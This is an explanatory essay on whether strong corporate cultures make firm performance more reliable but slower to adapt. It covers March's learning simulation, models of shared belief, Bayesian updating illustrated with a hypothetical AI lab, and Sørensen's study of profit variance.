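# Strong corporate cultures, reliable performance and slow adaptation, with the case of AI labs

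## What a strong culture is, and why it might steady a firm and slow it

A company has a strong culture when its members widely share and strongly hold the same norms and values. Organizational researchers claim that this agreement makes performance more even from year to year while conditions are stable, but makes it harder for the company to learn when conditions shift. In 2002, the sociologist Jesper Sørensen tested both claims together using data on company profits.

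*Leading by Leveraging Culture* (Chatman and Cha, 2003) defines culture as a system of shared values (ideas about what is important) and norms (standards for appropriate attitudes and behavior). Colleagues enforce norms on one another through approval, embarrassment or exclusion, whereas rules are written down and enforced by managers. New members take on an organization's beliefs and norms through socialization, which may be a formal training course or just months of watching how experienced colleagues behave.

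The psychologist Edgar Schein traced culture to assumptions that members take for granted and may not notice. *Enhancing Organizational Performance* (National Research Council, 1997) describes these assumptions as the deepest of three layers in his account, beneath the values that managers profess and the visible structures and routines. This makes culture hard to measure, because a questionnaire may pick up passing attitudes and miss the underlying assumptions.

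### From bestseller to research problem

Managers embraced strong cultures before researchers had much evidence about them. American companies faced a threat from Japanese competitors in the early 1980s, and a run of popular books offered culture as an answer. Two of the best known, *In Search of Excellence* by Thomas Peters and Robert Waterman and *Corporate Cultures* by Terrence Deal and Allan Kennedy, came out in 1982. Deal and Kennedy wrote that a strong culture had "almost always been the driving force behind continuing success in American business". *The Corporate Culture Vultures*, a Fortune article from those years, cited a survey of 305 chief executives in which all but a handful thought strong corporate values were important to success. Academics were less enthusiastic, and Siehl and Martin (1989), in *Organizational Culture*, attributed the growth of the research partly to a "tantalizing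 promise" of better financial performance. The National Research Council, drawing on their later work, explained that this promise is hard to check because researchers disagree about how to measure culture, and because success may shape a culture as much as the reverse.

The early evidence was thin. In *Organizational Culture and Organizational Effectiveness*, Denison and Mishra analyzed questionnaires that the heads of 969 organizations had returned by the end of 1987. Executives who described their organizations as highly consistent, meaning that members shared beliefs and values, rated overall performance at 5.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.0 where consistency was low. The differences on the five more specific measures, such as sales growth, market share and cash flow, were small enough to be due to chance. The same executive usually rated both the culture and the results, so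 a good year could have influenced both ratings.

### What "strong" has meant

In 1988 the management scholar Saffold raised another doubt, pointing out that some writers used "strong" to mean widely shared and others used it to mean good (recounted in Kotrba, Gillespie and colleagues, 2012, *Do consistent corporate cultures have better business performance?*).

*Parsing organizational culture* (Chatman, Caldwell and colleagues, 2014) separates two things that the "shared" sense mixes. Culture consensus is how far members agree about the organization's norms as a whole. Norm intensity is how forcefully they hold and enforce a particular norm. A strong culture needs both, but a company can have either without the other. If accountants care fiercely about detail and researchers care just as fiercely about something else, the company has intensity but little consensus, which Chatman and colleagues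 call "warring factions". If everyone knows what top management values but nobody minds when a colleague ignores it, the culture is "vacuous". Chatman and Cha think vacuous cultures are more common than warring factions.

Whether a norm is good depends on norm content, the behavior it calls for, such as care, speed or willingness to experiment. Strong norms can encourage the wrong behavior. In a classic study that Chatman and Cha retell, workers at Western Electric's Hawthorne plant had agreed among themselves how much each person should produce. They shunned colleagues who produced too much or too little, and few people strayed from the norm. The culture was strong by the tests of agreement and intensity, and it held output down.

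Measuring a culture's strength separately from its content and results makes it possible to test whether strong cultures perform well. If "strong" meant "good", Hawthorne's culture would not count as strong, and the only reason would be its low output. Any other company that performed badly would lose the label in the same way, so the claim that strong cultures perform well would be circular and no data could disprove it.

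### Why agreement might steady a firm

Chatman once went shopping for shoes at Nordstrom, an American department store known for its service. As Chatman and Cha tell it, a sales assistant named Lance politely showed her nine pairs, but the store did not have the combination of size, color and style that she wanted. As she was leaving, a second assistant, Howard, offered to telephone other branches. He found the shoes at Macy's, a competitor, and had them sent to her home overnight, and Nordstrom paid for the delivery. On her way out she overheard Howard, who was not Lance's boss, tell Lance, "You really let us down."

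The reproach is a case of informal control. No manager was watching, and probably no manual told staff to send customers' orders to Macy's. Denison and Mishra call the general idea the "consistency hypothesis", which is that internalized values coordinate people better than explicit rules do, particularly in unforeseen situations. The control can be heavy. O'Reilly, a management scholar who treats culture as a mechanism for social control, compared strong-culture firms with cults and religious organizations and found similar techniques, including commitment built in small steps and consistent cues from fellow workers.

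Shared norms also align goals. Howard did not have to work out whether helping a rival make a sale was disloyal, because the norm in that store was to put the customer's satisfaction first. Chatman and Cha make the same point on a larger scale with Southwest Airlines, where employees from different departments helped get a plane ready for its next flight in 15 minutes, while competitors averaged 35. When they wrote, the airline had been profitable for 28 consecutive years, which is a striking record, though people write about Southwest because it succeeded.

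The remaining benefit is motivation. People try harder for a goal they regard as their own, and for colleagues they would hate to disappoint.

All this could improve service, and could also make it more consistent. If every assistant behaves like Howard, a customer gets much the same treatment on a quiet Tuesday as on a busy Saturday, whoever is on duty and whether or not the manager is in. The store has fewer bad days, and may have fewer surprising days of any kind.

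### Why agreement might slow it

In an imaginary shoe department with the same norms, more and more customers want to pay little and leave quickly, and they care less whether an assistant will telephone all over town for them.

The staff may detect the change late. They all believe that attentive service sells shoes, so when sales fall, the natural explanation is that somebody has been slacking, and they respond by being more attentive. The National Research Council notes that managers can read identical events as opportunities or as threats, and that culture supplies the framework for interpreting them. When everyone shares the same framework, they can mistake an early warning for an ordinary lapse.

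The firm may also employ few people who believe anything else. The department hired assistants who loved service, and those who found the fuss excessive left or never applied. Chatman and Cha, who recommend hiring for cultural fit, warn that recruiters tend to pick people like themselves. Some doubters may remain and keep quiet. Chatman and colleagues review work by psychologists who argue that strong norms lead people to adopt the dominant view, or at least to affirm it in front of their peers. If people only affirm it, a manager who asked around would overestimate how much they agreed.

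Last, a good idea from a dissenter may not spread. For example, a new assistant who used to work for a discount chain might leave customers alone to browse and sell more shoes that way. A colleague who saw the unattended customers would correct her, just as Howard corrected Lance, and she would stop before anyone had compared the sales figures. Such corrections kept standards up last year, but this one would keep the firm from finding out that its standards need changing. Proposing something new is risky even without such enforcement. Chatman and Cha describe a study in which outside observers watched product development meetings and repeatedly rated the person pitching an idea as the least intelligent in the room.

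This seems to clash with the consistency hypothesis, which holds that shared values are most useful in unfamiliar situations. Both can be true, depending on what is unfamiliar. A firm that values attention to customers can still rely on that value when a customer makes an odd request, but the value is out of date if customers no longer want attention. Denison and Mishra, following Schein, expect an organization in a new situation to try the responses that worked before. If the situation is unlike the old ones, its members must first unlearn those responses.

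James March, who published a simulation of organizational learning in 1991, gave the field its terms for the trade-off. Exploitation is refining what an organization already knows how to do, and exploration is searching for new methods, technologies or purposes whose returns are uncertain. Howard's phone calls are exploitation at its best, and the new assistant's experiment is a small piece of exploration. A strong culture helps mainly with exploitation, and the harm it does is mainly to exploration.

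Chatman and colleagues think this picture overlooks the content of norms. At the chipmaker Intel, employees practiced "constructive confrontation," an intensely held norm of arguing and challenging current practice. People who conform to a norm like that do not all behave alike. On this view, a strong culture could still adapt if its members agree on norms that include taking risks and trying things out. The objection is logically sound, but it leaves open how many strong-culture firms have such a norm. It also leaves open whether employees may challenge the company's basic beliefs, since Intel's engineers could dispute a chip design without anyone asking whether Intel should make chips.

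### Even results and good results

More even performance is not necessarily better performance, though discussions of culture often treat the two as the same. The yearly returns of two invented firms over five years illustrate the difference.

| Year | Firm A | Firm B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9% | 2% |
| 2 | 10% | 18% |
| 3 | 11% | 5% |
| 4 | 10% | 21% |
| 5 | 10% | 4% |
| Average | 10% | 10% |

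The averages are identical. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 0.4 for Firm A and 62 for Firm B. A lender would much prefer Firm A. But a third firm that earned a poor return of exactly 1% every year would have a variance of zero.

Performance reliability, which is what the claim about strong cultures concerns, is slightly different again. It is how little a firm's results vary around the level that its characteristics predict. Suppose a firm's returns climb from 6% to 14% in even steps, and a statistical model that accounts for its size and industry predicts each of those figures. The returns vary considerably around their own average, yet the firm is perfectly reliable because they always match the prediction. Even specialists blur the distinction. Chatman and colleagues summarize Sørensen's study as finding "less reliable and ultimately weaker" results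 for strong-culture firms in turbulent environments, although its central finding concerns reliability.

### Effects that depend on other conditions

Industry volatility is how unstable an industry's conditions are. Sørensen measured it by how strongly share prices move with the market. The two-part claim is that the effect of culture differs between low and high volatility, which statisticians call an interaction.

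A regression is a calculation that estimates how an outcome differs with each of several factors while holding the others fixed. In its plainest form it gives each factor a single effect, so a strong culture would narrow the yearly swing in returns by the same amount in every industry. An interaction term lets the effect of one factor depend on the level of another. Here is an invented example, in which "strong" and "volatile" equal 1 for firms that fit the description and 0 for the rest:

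swing in returns = 6 − 3 × strong + 6 × volatile + 2 × (strong × volatile)

In a stable industry, returns swing by 6 percentage points at an ordinary firm and by 3 at a strong-culture firm. In a volatile industry, the figures are 12 and 11. The benefit of a strong culture therefore shrinks from 3 points to 1, and this 2-point difference is the interaction effect. The strong-culture firm is still a little steadier in the volatile industry, and would be less steady only if the interaction were larger than 3 points. A significant interaction in a published table can therefore mean that the benefit shrinks, disappears or becomes a harm, and readers have to add the coefficients to find out which.

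Conditions other than volatility might also matter. Chatman and colleagues predicted that the effect of consensus would depend on the intensity of a company's norm for adaptability. Kotrba and colleagues expected the value of agreement to depend on a company's other cultural traits, reasoning that a consistent company with no capacity to adapt would consistently resist change.

### Founding beliefs

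In the imaginary shoe department, the trouble began with the claim that attentive service sells shoes. A claim like this about the world, or one about strategy, becomes a founding belief when founders build it into an organization's purpose, hiring and plans. Hiring can fix a belief in place especially firmly. In the late 1990s, according to Chatman and Cha, the network equipment maker Cisco looked for recruits who were frugal, smart, indifferent to status and enthusiastic about the future of the internet. That enthusiasm rests on a forecast, and a company that selects for it will have few employees inclined to notice if the forecast goes wrong.

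Updating means changing a belief, and the decisions based on it, in proportion to new evidence. A company can fail at this by changing too little or by overreacting to each piece of news, so holding steady has some benefits. Chatman and Cha report a study of 173 young technology companies in which those founded on a strong culture and hiring for fit went public sooner, while those that switched their employment model as they aged were less successful. This is limited evidence about updating, since an employment model is not a belief about the world, and companies may switch because they are already in trouble. Still, changing what the founders built probably does some harm in itself, whether or not the founders were right.

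Some companies that develop the most advanced AI began with firm beliefs about how powerful and how dangerous the technology would become, and the evidence on both now changes within months. If their cultures are strong, would they be slow to respond to what they learn about models, risks or strategy?

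## Formal models of shared belief, learning and change

A formal model is a set of explicit rules, written as equations or as a computer program, for how the members of an imaginary organization form and change their beliefs. Researchers can rerun the model with a weaker culture to see whether the organization adapts faster, which they can't do with a real company's history. The model can show that a result would follow if people behaved by these rules, but not whether real people behave that way or how large the effect is in real firms.

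### March's simulation

March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, simulated an organization of 50 people in a world of 30 facts. Each fact has a random value of 1 or −1. One fact might be whether customers want attentive service, with 1 for yes and −1 for no. Each person's belief about a fact is 1, −1 or 0, where 0 means no opinion. The organization also has a code, March's name for the beliefs stored in its procedures, norms and rules. The code starts at 0 on every fact.

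In each period, members learn from the code. Wherever the code contains a belief that differs from a member's, the member adopts the code's belief with probability p1, the rate of socialization. The code also learns, but only from members who are right about more of the 30 facts than it is. If most of these members disagree with the code about a fact, the code may switch to their view. It stays the same with probability (1 − p2)^k, where p2 is the rate at which the code learns and k is the number of these members who disagree with the code minus the number who agree. For example, if six of eight disagree and p2 is 0.5, then k is 4 and the code has a 6% chance of staying the same.

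Nobody in this model observes customers, so a true belief enters the code only if some members happened to start with it. The program identifies the better-informed members by comparing their beliefs with the true values, which no real company can do.

Members and the code gradually come to agree until they hold the same belief, right or wrong, about every fact, and nothing changes after that. March ran the simulation 80 times for each combination of learning rates and compared what proportion of reality the organization had right at that point.

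Fast socialization led to less final knowledge. Suppose the code is wrong about a fact and a few members are right. If p1 is 0.9, the chance that one of those members still holds the true belief after two periods is 1%. If p1 is 0.1, it is 81%. The code can learn only from people who disagree with it, and under fast socialization nearly all of them adopt its beliefs before it has learned from them. By far the best results came from a code that learned quickly from members who were slow to adopt it. When socialization was fast, a code that learned more slowly did better, probably because a fast-learning code picks up early mistakes that everybody then copies.

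This can happen without any member being foolish. The code is consistently more accurate than the average person, so adopting it usually makes a newcomer better informed, but the organization bears the loss later. March also mixed fast learners (p1 of 0.9) with slow ones (0.1), and the mixed group ended up knowing more than a uniform group with the same average rate. The slow learners supplied most of the improvements while the fast learners got most of the benefit, which, as March points out, leaves individuals with no obvious reason to be slow. The shoe assistant who came from a discount chain, for example, would be a slow learner, and her colleagues would keep correcting her.

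These comparisons are of final knowledge. Slow learners take longer to reach it, and the model includes no penalty for the delay. A company that needs a tolerable answer this quarter could sensibly prefer fast socialization, even knowing that slower socialization would produce a better answer later.

### Turnover when the world changes

March then added turnover to the model. In each period every member has some chance of quitting and being replaced by a recruit with random beliefs. Recruits know less on average than the people they replace, but when socialization was fast, moderate turnover still improved the code's accuracy after 20 periods. Most of what the old-timers know is already in the code, whereas a newcomer is occasionally right about something the code has wrong. When socialization was slow, turnover only did harm, because people left before they had learned much.

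Turnover matters more when the facts change. March gave each of the 30 facts a 2% chance of flipping in each period and set both learning rates at 0.5. With no turnover, the code became more accurate for a while, then got worse until it was no better than guessing. Once everyone agreed, the code had no differing beliefs to learn from, so it could not correct for facts that flipped later. With 10% turnover per period, the code stayed moderately accurate throughout.

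The decay is so complete because members learn only from one another. In a real company, people also see sales figures, and some will believe them. March's model can't show how much this would slow the decay, because it includes no such figures and the effect depends on how people interpret them. The model's periods also don't correspond to months or years, so its 10% turnover rate doesn't indicate how much turnover a company should want.

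The benefit of turnover also depends on who replaces the people who leave. Recruits in March's model are random, and he warned that recruits closer to the existing code would make turnover much less useful as a source of exploration. A company that hired only people who already shared its beliefs could replace a tenth of its staff every year and learn almost nothing from the newcomers.

### Reliability and coming first

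March used a separate model to examine how reliability affects a firm's chance of winning a competition. Each firm's performance is a random draw from a bell curve, and the best performer wins. Against a single rival, a higher average always helps and the spread of a firm's results makes no difference. With more rivals, the spread matters more, since the winner is likely to be a firm with an exceptionally good draw.

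In an invented example, eleven identical firms each have a 9% chance of coming first. Suppose one of them raises its average performance by 0.3 standard deviations and halves the spread of its results, as a firm might if everybody learned to do the job in the same good way. Its average is now the highest, but its chance of coming first drops to about 5%. Its chance of coming last also drops, to less than 1%. A strong culture that made results more consistent would therefore suit a firm that mainly needs to survive, but could hurt one in a race where only the leader gains much.

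### Why members end up believing the same things

Recruits in March's model arrive with random beliefs, but *On the origin of shared beliefs (and corporate culture)* (Van den Steen, 2010) explains why real recruits probably do not. In its model, ordinary hiring and work lead people to share beliefs, often without anyone intending it.

People prefer to work with those who share their beliefs because they think such colleagues "will do the right thing", as Van den Steen puts it. Suppose a manager is 80% sure that customers want attentive service, and is hiring someone who will decide alone how to treat them. The manager thinks an applicant who agrees has an 80% chance of deciding correctly and one who disagrees has a 20% chance. The manager therefore prefers the applicant who agrees, and sees this as hiring for good judgment. Applicants make the same calculation about the manager, so those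 who disagree tend to look elsewhere.

The pull toward agreement grows with the manager's confidence. The gap between the two applicants is 60 percentage points in this example, but it would be 90 points for a manager who was 95% sure and only 10 points for one who was 55% sure. The gap also matters more when the employee makes important decisions. Both effects hold whether or not the manager is right. They fit two of Van den Steen's predictions, that culture will be stronger where the manager has strong beliefs and where employees make important decisions.

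Beliefs also converge after people are hired, through what Van den Steen calls manager-directed joint learning. The manager's beliefs influence what the firm tries, and employees then learn from the same results. Their agreement is therefore less informative than it looks. If fifty colleagues were all convinced by the same product launch, someone who treats their opinions as fifty independent pieces of evidence will be far too confident.

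Van den Steen also predicts that older and more successful firms have stronger cultures, which gives a theoretical reason for the National Research Council's warning that success may shape a culture.

*Set in Stone*, a 2026 paper on the persistence of corporate culture, draws on Van den Steen's argument that shared beliefs allow managers to delegate more and monitor less.

People can still enforce norms that go against their own beliefs and values, and Li and Van den Steen (2019) analyze why in *Birds of a Feather . . . Enforce Social Norms?* In the shoe department, most of the staff might privately have concluded that customers want to be left alone, but if each of them still scolds a colleague who leaves a customer alone, the store will be run as before.

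### How a culture outlasts its members

The organizational researchers Harrison and Carroll modeled how a culture can last even though people keep leaving. Their model combines hiring, socialization and employee turnover. According to Brahm and Poblete (2024), in *Organizational Culture, Adaptation, and Performance*, socialization in the original 1991 version comes from both the culture that management advocates and the beliefs of peers. Harrison and Carroll added growth at a rate fixed in advance and looked at how long a culture took to settle and how varied beliefs remained. They compared several kinds of organization, including Japanese firms with long-term employment, government bureaucracies and American corporations with distant relationships with their employees.

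A much cruder calculation shows how a culture can survive turnover. Each employee has a score from 0 to 1 for how closely they fit the culture. Every year, socialization closes 40% of the gap between each employee's score and 1. Then 20% of the staff leave, and recruits with a score of 0.5 replace them. The average score settles at 0.81, even though only about a tenth of the original employees remain after ten years.

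| Newcomers each year, as a share of staff | Recruits' score on arrival | Average score once it settles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.5 | 0.81 |
| 40% | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 40% | 0.8 | 0.88 |

Rapid growth weakens the culture if the company hires ordinary applicants, because newcomers make up a larger share of the staff. But a company in the model that hires more selectively can double its intake of newcomers and end up with a stronger culture than before, if they score above about 0.7 on arrival. Fast growth is therefore poor evidence of a weakened culture unless one also knows whom the company hired.

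Average beliefs across a firm can hide differences between long-serving and new employees. In *Organizational Demography and Culture*, Carroll and Harrison (1998) used their model to relate variation in employees' length of service to variation in their culture. A firm with a core of founders and many recent hires might have two rather different sets of beliefs.

Harrison and Carroll did not model any effect on performance. Their approach can explain how a culture lasts, but whether that is good for the firm depends on whether the beliefs the culture preserves are still true.

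### When shared beliefs help a firm adapt

Brahm and Poblete's model starts with a firm in which everyone has the same beliefs and values. They conclude that such a firm need not be slow to adapt if its beliefs are accurate.

Their running example is a sales force. From time to time the market changes and the old sales methods stop working, but nobody can tell for certain when this has happened. Each salesperson either copies a colleague's method, which is cheap and may be out of date, or works out a new one, which is expensive and always fits the current market. Brahm and Poblete call copying "tradition" and working it out afresh "innovation". A method that fits is worth 1 and a method that does not fit is worth 0. If C is the cost of innovating, c the cost of copying, and r the share of colleagues whose methods worked before any change, the payoffs are:

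| | Market unchanged | Market changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Innovation | 1 − C | 1 − C |
| Tradition | r − c | −c |

With invented costs of 0.5 for innovating and 0.1 for copying, and 90% of colleagues using a method that worked, the two choices are equally good when there is a one in three chance that a change has made the method useless. Below that, copying is better, so some adherence to tradition is sensible when innovating costs much more than copying. For example, a salesperson who thinks there is a 30% chance that the old method has just become useless should still use it.

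Salespeople look at a signal, such as the number of sales they lost, to judge whether the market has changed. The chance of a signal above some level s is e^(−s) if nothing has changed and e^(−λs) if something has, where λ is a number between 0 and 1. A lower λ makes high signals more likely after a change, so the change is easier to detect. Brahm and Poblete assume that accurate beliefs about how the business works lower λ. For example, a sales force that thinks all customers care only about price may misread a drop in sales that happened because customers started to care more about quality.

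Suppose salespeople innovate whenever the signal is above 2. In an ordinary year, 14% of them innovate unnecessarily. In a year when the market changes, 25% innovate if λ is 0.7 and 82% if λ is 0.1. Everyone else copies an obsolete method, so these are also the shares who have a working method immediately after the change. The firm with the less accurate beliefs would need ten more years without a change to reach the 82% that the other firm reached immediately.

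In the full model, the threshold changes as salespeople copy the habits of those who do best. Brahm and Poblete set the chance of a market change at 10% per period and varied λ from 0.7 to 0.1. Performance rose steadily as beliefs became more accurate. Total innovation fell because people wasted less of it in quiet periods, though more of it happened when it was needed.

They also studied how strongly the firm values helping colleagues. Help makes copying easier, so new methods spread more easily, but too much help makes copying so attractive that too few people innovate. Performance rose and then fell as the firm valued help more strongly, peaking at about 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 0.6. The exact figure depends on the costs they chose. The two parts of culture reinforce each other, because help is worth more when the methods it spreads are up to date. Members gain recognition from helping,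 and would like the firm to value it more strongly than is best for the firm.

Brahm and Poblete acknowledge that they come close to assuming the benefit of accurate beliefs. A more serious limit of the model is that beliefs stay equally accurate after the market changes. Brahm and Poblete suggest that the beliefs may be abstract enough to survive ("some customers prioritize price, but others prioritize quality and service"), or that the firm can revise them at no cost. Neither is true for the imaginary shoe department, whose shared belief that customers want attention stopped being true. Salespeople in the model also do not know how accurate their beliefs are. This seems realistic, and it means that a firm cannot tell from its confidence whether its culture is helping.

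Brahm and Poblete argue that accuracy can make up for the diversity lost in a strong culture. Their model does not test this, because everybody in it agrees from the start. They compare accurate agreement with inaccurate agreement, whereas March compared organizations that kept their disagreements for longer with organizations that lost them quickly. The two models are compatible, since accurate shared beliefs would help a firm recognize a change, but the firm could still be slow to discover that one of those beliefs had become false.

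Shared principles may also help people coordinate after a change. Robert Gibbons and colleagues, whose work Brahm and Poblete discuss, argue that a principle such as "prioritize customers" helps people know what to expect from one another, so they can settle on a new way of working together. This assumes that everyone has already understood the change, which is often the hard part.

Taken together, the models imply that a strong culture would help a firm adapt under fairly specific conditions. Its shared beliefs have to be accurate about how the business works, and general enough that the change does not overturn them. Enough people have to be willing to accept the drawbacks of trying something new, and their colleagues have to adopt what works. If the change does overturn a shared belief, the firm also needs people who already doubted it and had not yet been persuaded to believe it.

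It is less clear that leaders can bring these conditions about. Brahm and Poblete assume that leaders can influence both beliefs and values, although not easily. Loch, Ladas and Kavadias (2025), in *Organizational Culture, Innovation, and Competitive Performance*, give managers less control. In their model, front-line employees sort themselves into people who generate ideas and people who implement them, and managers can only nudge the resulting culture by influencing a norm about sharing. Loch and colleagues find that a culture left to itself does not produce the best performance, but that guidance from managers may or may not improve performance. Competition sometimes improves it instead by favoring firms with better cultures, which then spread through the industry, but this would be slow to help a firm with one of the worse cultures.

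### Rational delay

A firm that keeps a belief after contrary evidence has arrived may be reasoning correctly. Suppose an AI lab believes that a training method will keep working as its models get larger, and puts the odds at 9 to 1, or 90%. Suppose also that a trial fails 20% of the time if the belief is true and 60% of the time if it is false. Each failure is then three times as likely if the belief is false, so under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, each failure divides the odds by three. One failure lowers them to 3 to 1, a second to 1 to 1, and a third to 1 to 3. A lab that still favored the method after one failure and was undecided after two would be updating correctly.

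Now suppose that members discount each failure, perhaps by blaming the team that ran the trial, and treat it as only 1.5 times as likely if the belief is false as if it is true. The odds fall from 9 to 6, then to 4, and drop below even only after the sixth failure. The table compares these two labs with a third that gives each failure its full weight but starts at odds of 300 to 1.

| Failures so far | Starts at 9 to 1, full weight | Starts at 9 to 1, discounts | Starts at 300 to 1, full weight |
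| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 99.7% |
| 1 | 75% | 86% | 99% |
| 2 | 50% | 80% | 97% |
| 3 | 25% | 73% | 92% |
| 4 | 10% | 64% | 79% |
| 5 | 4% | 54% | 55% |
| 6 | 1% | 44% | 29% |

The discounting lab and the very confident lab both change their minds at the sixth failure, so an outsider who knew only when they changed course could not tell them apart. Yet only the discounting lab gave the evidence too little weight. The very confident lab may have been wrong to start at 300 to 1, but that would be a separate mistake, and it might have had good reasons. With each failure, the odds fall by a factor of three at the very confident lab and by a factor of 1.5 at the discounting lab. To see this difference, an outsider would need the forecasts each lab made along the way, preferably as numbers.

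Van den Steen's hiring mechanism could produce the confident lab, since managers with strong beliefs recruit people who share them. The discounting lab is more like the shoe department that blamed every bad month on slacking.

Discounting does more damage when the results are mixed. A trial has an 80% chance of success if the belief is true and a 40% chance if it is false, so a success doubles the odds that the belief is true and a failure cuts them to a third. If successes and failures alternate, a lab that gives both their full weight lowers its odds from 9 to 6 to 4 over two pairs of trials. A lab that counts successes in full but discounts failures, so that each failure cuts the odds only to two thirds, raises its odds from 9 to 12 to 16, even though the same trials count against the belief.

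Some discounting is correct. If three trials failed because of the same software bug, they are closer to one failure than to three, and dividing the odds by three for each would be an overreaction. Whether members have a good reason to discount depends on the particular trials, and a strong culture might make it harder for them to raise that question.

Even odds are also the wrong threshold for many decisions. If wrongly trusting a model would be nine times as bad as taking a needless precaution, the expected losses are equal when the odds that the model is safe are 9 to 1. At that point, a single contrary result makes the precaution worthwhile, even though the lab can still be right to think that the model is probably safe.

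All these labs at least had failures to consider. If everyone in a lab expects a method to work, there may be nobody who wants to run a trial in which it would fail. March worried about this loss of exploration. Such a lab could weigh every result it saw correctly and still hold a false belief for years.

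## Ratings by rival executives and the variance of company profits

Formal models don't show how much a strong culture affects real companies. Sørensen's study of profits is the best-known attempt to measure this. It uses ratings that two Harvard Business School professors, John Kotter and James Heskett, had collected to find out whether companies with strong cultures performed better on average. The sociologist Ronald Burt then used the ratings to study whether the answer depended on competition, and Sørensen used them to study how consistently companies performed. A flaw in the ratings would affect all of this work, so it provides less independent evidence than it would if each study had used separate ratings.

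### Asking the competition

Kotter and Heskett (1992), in *Corporate Culture and Performance*, surveyed the top six officers of large American companies about the other companies in their industries. According to Chatman and colleagues, the officers were asked three things about a company: how commonly its managers spoke of its "style" or way of doing things, whether it had made its values known through a creed and consistently tried to get managers to follow them, and how far it kept to long-standing policies and practices, not just those of its current chief executive. Kotter and Heskett averaged the answers to give each company a score.

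In 1992, Kirkus Reviews praised *Corporate Culture and Performance* for using empirical evidence instead of anecdotes, with data on more than 200 companies in 22 industries over 11 years. Later analyses used somewhat fewer companies or industries. Marchetti and Puranam (2022), in *Organizational cultural strength as the negative cross-entropy of mindshare*, count 180 companies in 19 markets, and Sørensen's study covers 18 industries.

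Rivals can compare the companies in their industry, whereas many employees know only their own. Employees of a strong-culture company may also exaggerate how much they agree with one another. But rivals see little of daily life inside the companies they rate. An executive at another store might know about Nordstrom's reputation for service, but would not have overheard Howard telling Lance off.

The questions also fit the definition of a strong culture only loosely. Sørensen acknowledged that the score does not directly measure consensus within a company, and Chatman and colleagues regard it as a mixture of consensus and intensity. A vacuous culture could score well if managers talked constantly about the company's style and had published a creed, even if nobody minded when a colleague ignored it.

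The question about long-standing policies lowers the score of a company that has just replaced its policies, even if everyone supports the new ones. Companies often replace their policies after an unusually bad year, so this question alone could produce some link between high scores and steady results.

### Adaptive and unadaptive cultures

Companies with higher scores performed better on average, but the relationship was modest, and some companies with strong cultures did badly. The book's publisher, Simon & Schuster, presents it as a challenge to the belief that strong cultures create excellent performance.

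To explain the failures, Kotter and Heskett compared 12 successful companies with 10 less successful ones. They concluded that the successful companies had adaptive cultures. Managers there cared about customers, employees and shareholders, and they valued people at any level who started useful changes. In unadaptive cultures, managers cared mostly about themselves, their own work group or a favorite product, and they preferred order and low risk to initiative. An unadaptive culture could be just as strong, and would then enforce the wrong behavior, as the Hawthorne workers' norm did.

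This account is plausible, but the comparison is a weak test of it because Kotter and Heskett chose the companies by their performance and then looked for differences in culture. People who describe a company's culture usually know how well it has done, and are likely to call a successful company responsive and a struggling one inward-looking. Success also makes it easier to treat customers and staff generously. A better test would measure adaptability first and performance later, as Chatman and colleagues eventually did with employee surveys.

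Success may also make a company's culture unhealthy. According to the publisher's summary, Kotter and Heskett found that unhealthy cultures emerge easily in companies with a long record of success. If so, a company could have its strongest culture and best results shortly before the culture became a problem. Researchers who compared companies at that moment would conclude that strong cultures were good for business.

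### The same ratings and market competition

In *Contingent Organization as a Network Theory* (1994), Burt, Gabbay and colleagues used Kotter and Heskett's ratings to compare industries. They found that companies with stronger cultures performed better mainly in industries with intense competition.

An article from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business about Burt's research shows how this could mislead people who study only one industry. In its example, two consultants want to know whether a strong culture pays. One has good contacts in the beverage industry and studies ten companies there. Competition is low, so the consultant finds no benefit and tells clients not to waste money on culture. The other studies ten clothing companies, which compete fiercely, finds a benefit, and tells clients to build the strongest culture they can. Both report their data correctly, but their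 advice would be bad for a client in the other industry.

This is probably because a protected company can be inefficient and still make money. The Chicago Booth article argues that a company with a strong culture spends less on supervision and that its employees work longer hours. When rivals sell nearly the same product at nearly the same price, savings like these can decide which makes a profit.

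Competition is hard to measure. Economists often use concentration, the share of sales that goes to the largest companies. By this measure, American real estate would look extremely competitive, because even the largest firms handle only a small proportion of sales. But a few local brokerages may dominate a town, and much of the business comes through personal referrals.

In *Competition, contingency, and the external structure of markets* (2000), Burt, Guilarte and colleagues therefore inferred competition from profits. They estimated the profit margin that producers in each market should earn, given how that market buys from and sells to the rest of the economy. If producers earned more, Burt and colleagues reasoned that something must be protecting them and gave the market a lower score for "effective competition". With this measure, the benefit of a strong culture in Kotter and Heskett's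 data again depended on the market.

The method attributes all unexplained profit to weak competition. If producers earned more than expected for another reason, such as a patent boom or a run of good management, their market would still score as uncompetitive. Burt and colleagues warn that a variable is easier to misinterpret when it isn't observed directly. The 2000 analysis also uses the same culture ratings as the 1994 one, so it checks the measure of competition but not the measure of culture.

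### What Sørensen predicted

Kotter, Heskett and Burt studied how well companies performed, while *The Strength of Corporate Culture and the Reliability of Firm Performance* (Sørensen, 2002) focused mainly on how much their performance varied. Nobody had yet checked whether shared norms made results more consistent.

Sørensen expected strong-culture firms to be good at incremental change, meaning small improvements to what they already do, and to have trouble in more volatile environments. The reasoning draws on March's trade-off between exploitation and exploration. It led to three hypotheses:

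- Firms with stronger cultures have more reliable performance.
- This reliability benefit shrinks as industry volatility rises.
- The benefit of a strong culture for average performance also shrinks as industry volatility rises.

The study combined Kotter and Heskett's ratings with company accounts for 1979 to 1984. It measured performance by return on invested capital, which is a company's profit as a percentage of the money that shareholders and lenders have put into it, and by operating cash flow, which is the cash that the company's ordinary business brings in. Cash flow is a useful check on reported returns because a company has some freedom over when to record a profit, and can use that freedom to make its returns look smoother than its business is.

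### One equation for the level and one for the spread

Sørensen used two equations. The first, a linear equation for the mean, predicts each company's performance from its characteristics. The second, an equation for the variance, relates the size of the differences between actual and predicted performance to the strength of the company's culture and other factors.

In an invented example, the mean equation predicts returns of 10%, 11% and 12% for two companies over three years.

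| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Average squared miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction for both | 10% | 11% | 12% | |
| Company A's return | 12% | 10% | 13% | 2 |
| Company B's return | 14% | 6% | 13% | 14 |

Company A misses by 2, −1 and 1 points, and the average of the squares is 2. Company B misses by 4, −5 and 1 points, and the average of the squares is 14. If companies like A tend to have higher culture scores than companies like B, the variance equation will show that a strong culture is associated with more reliable performance.

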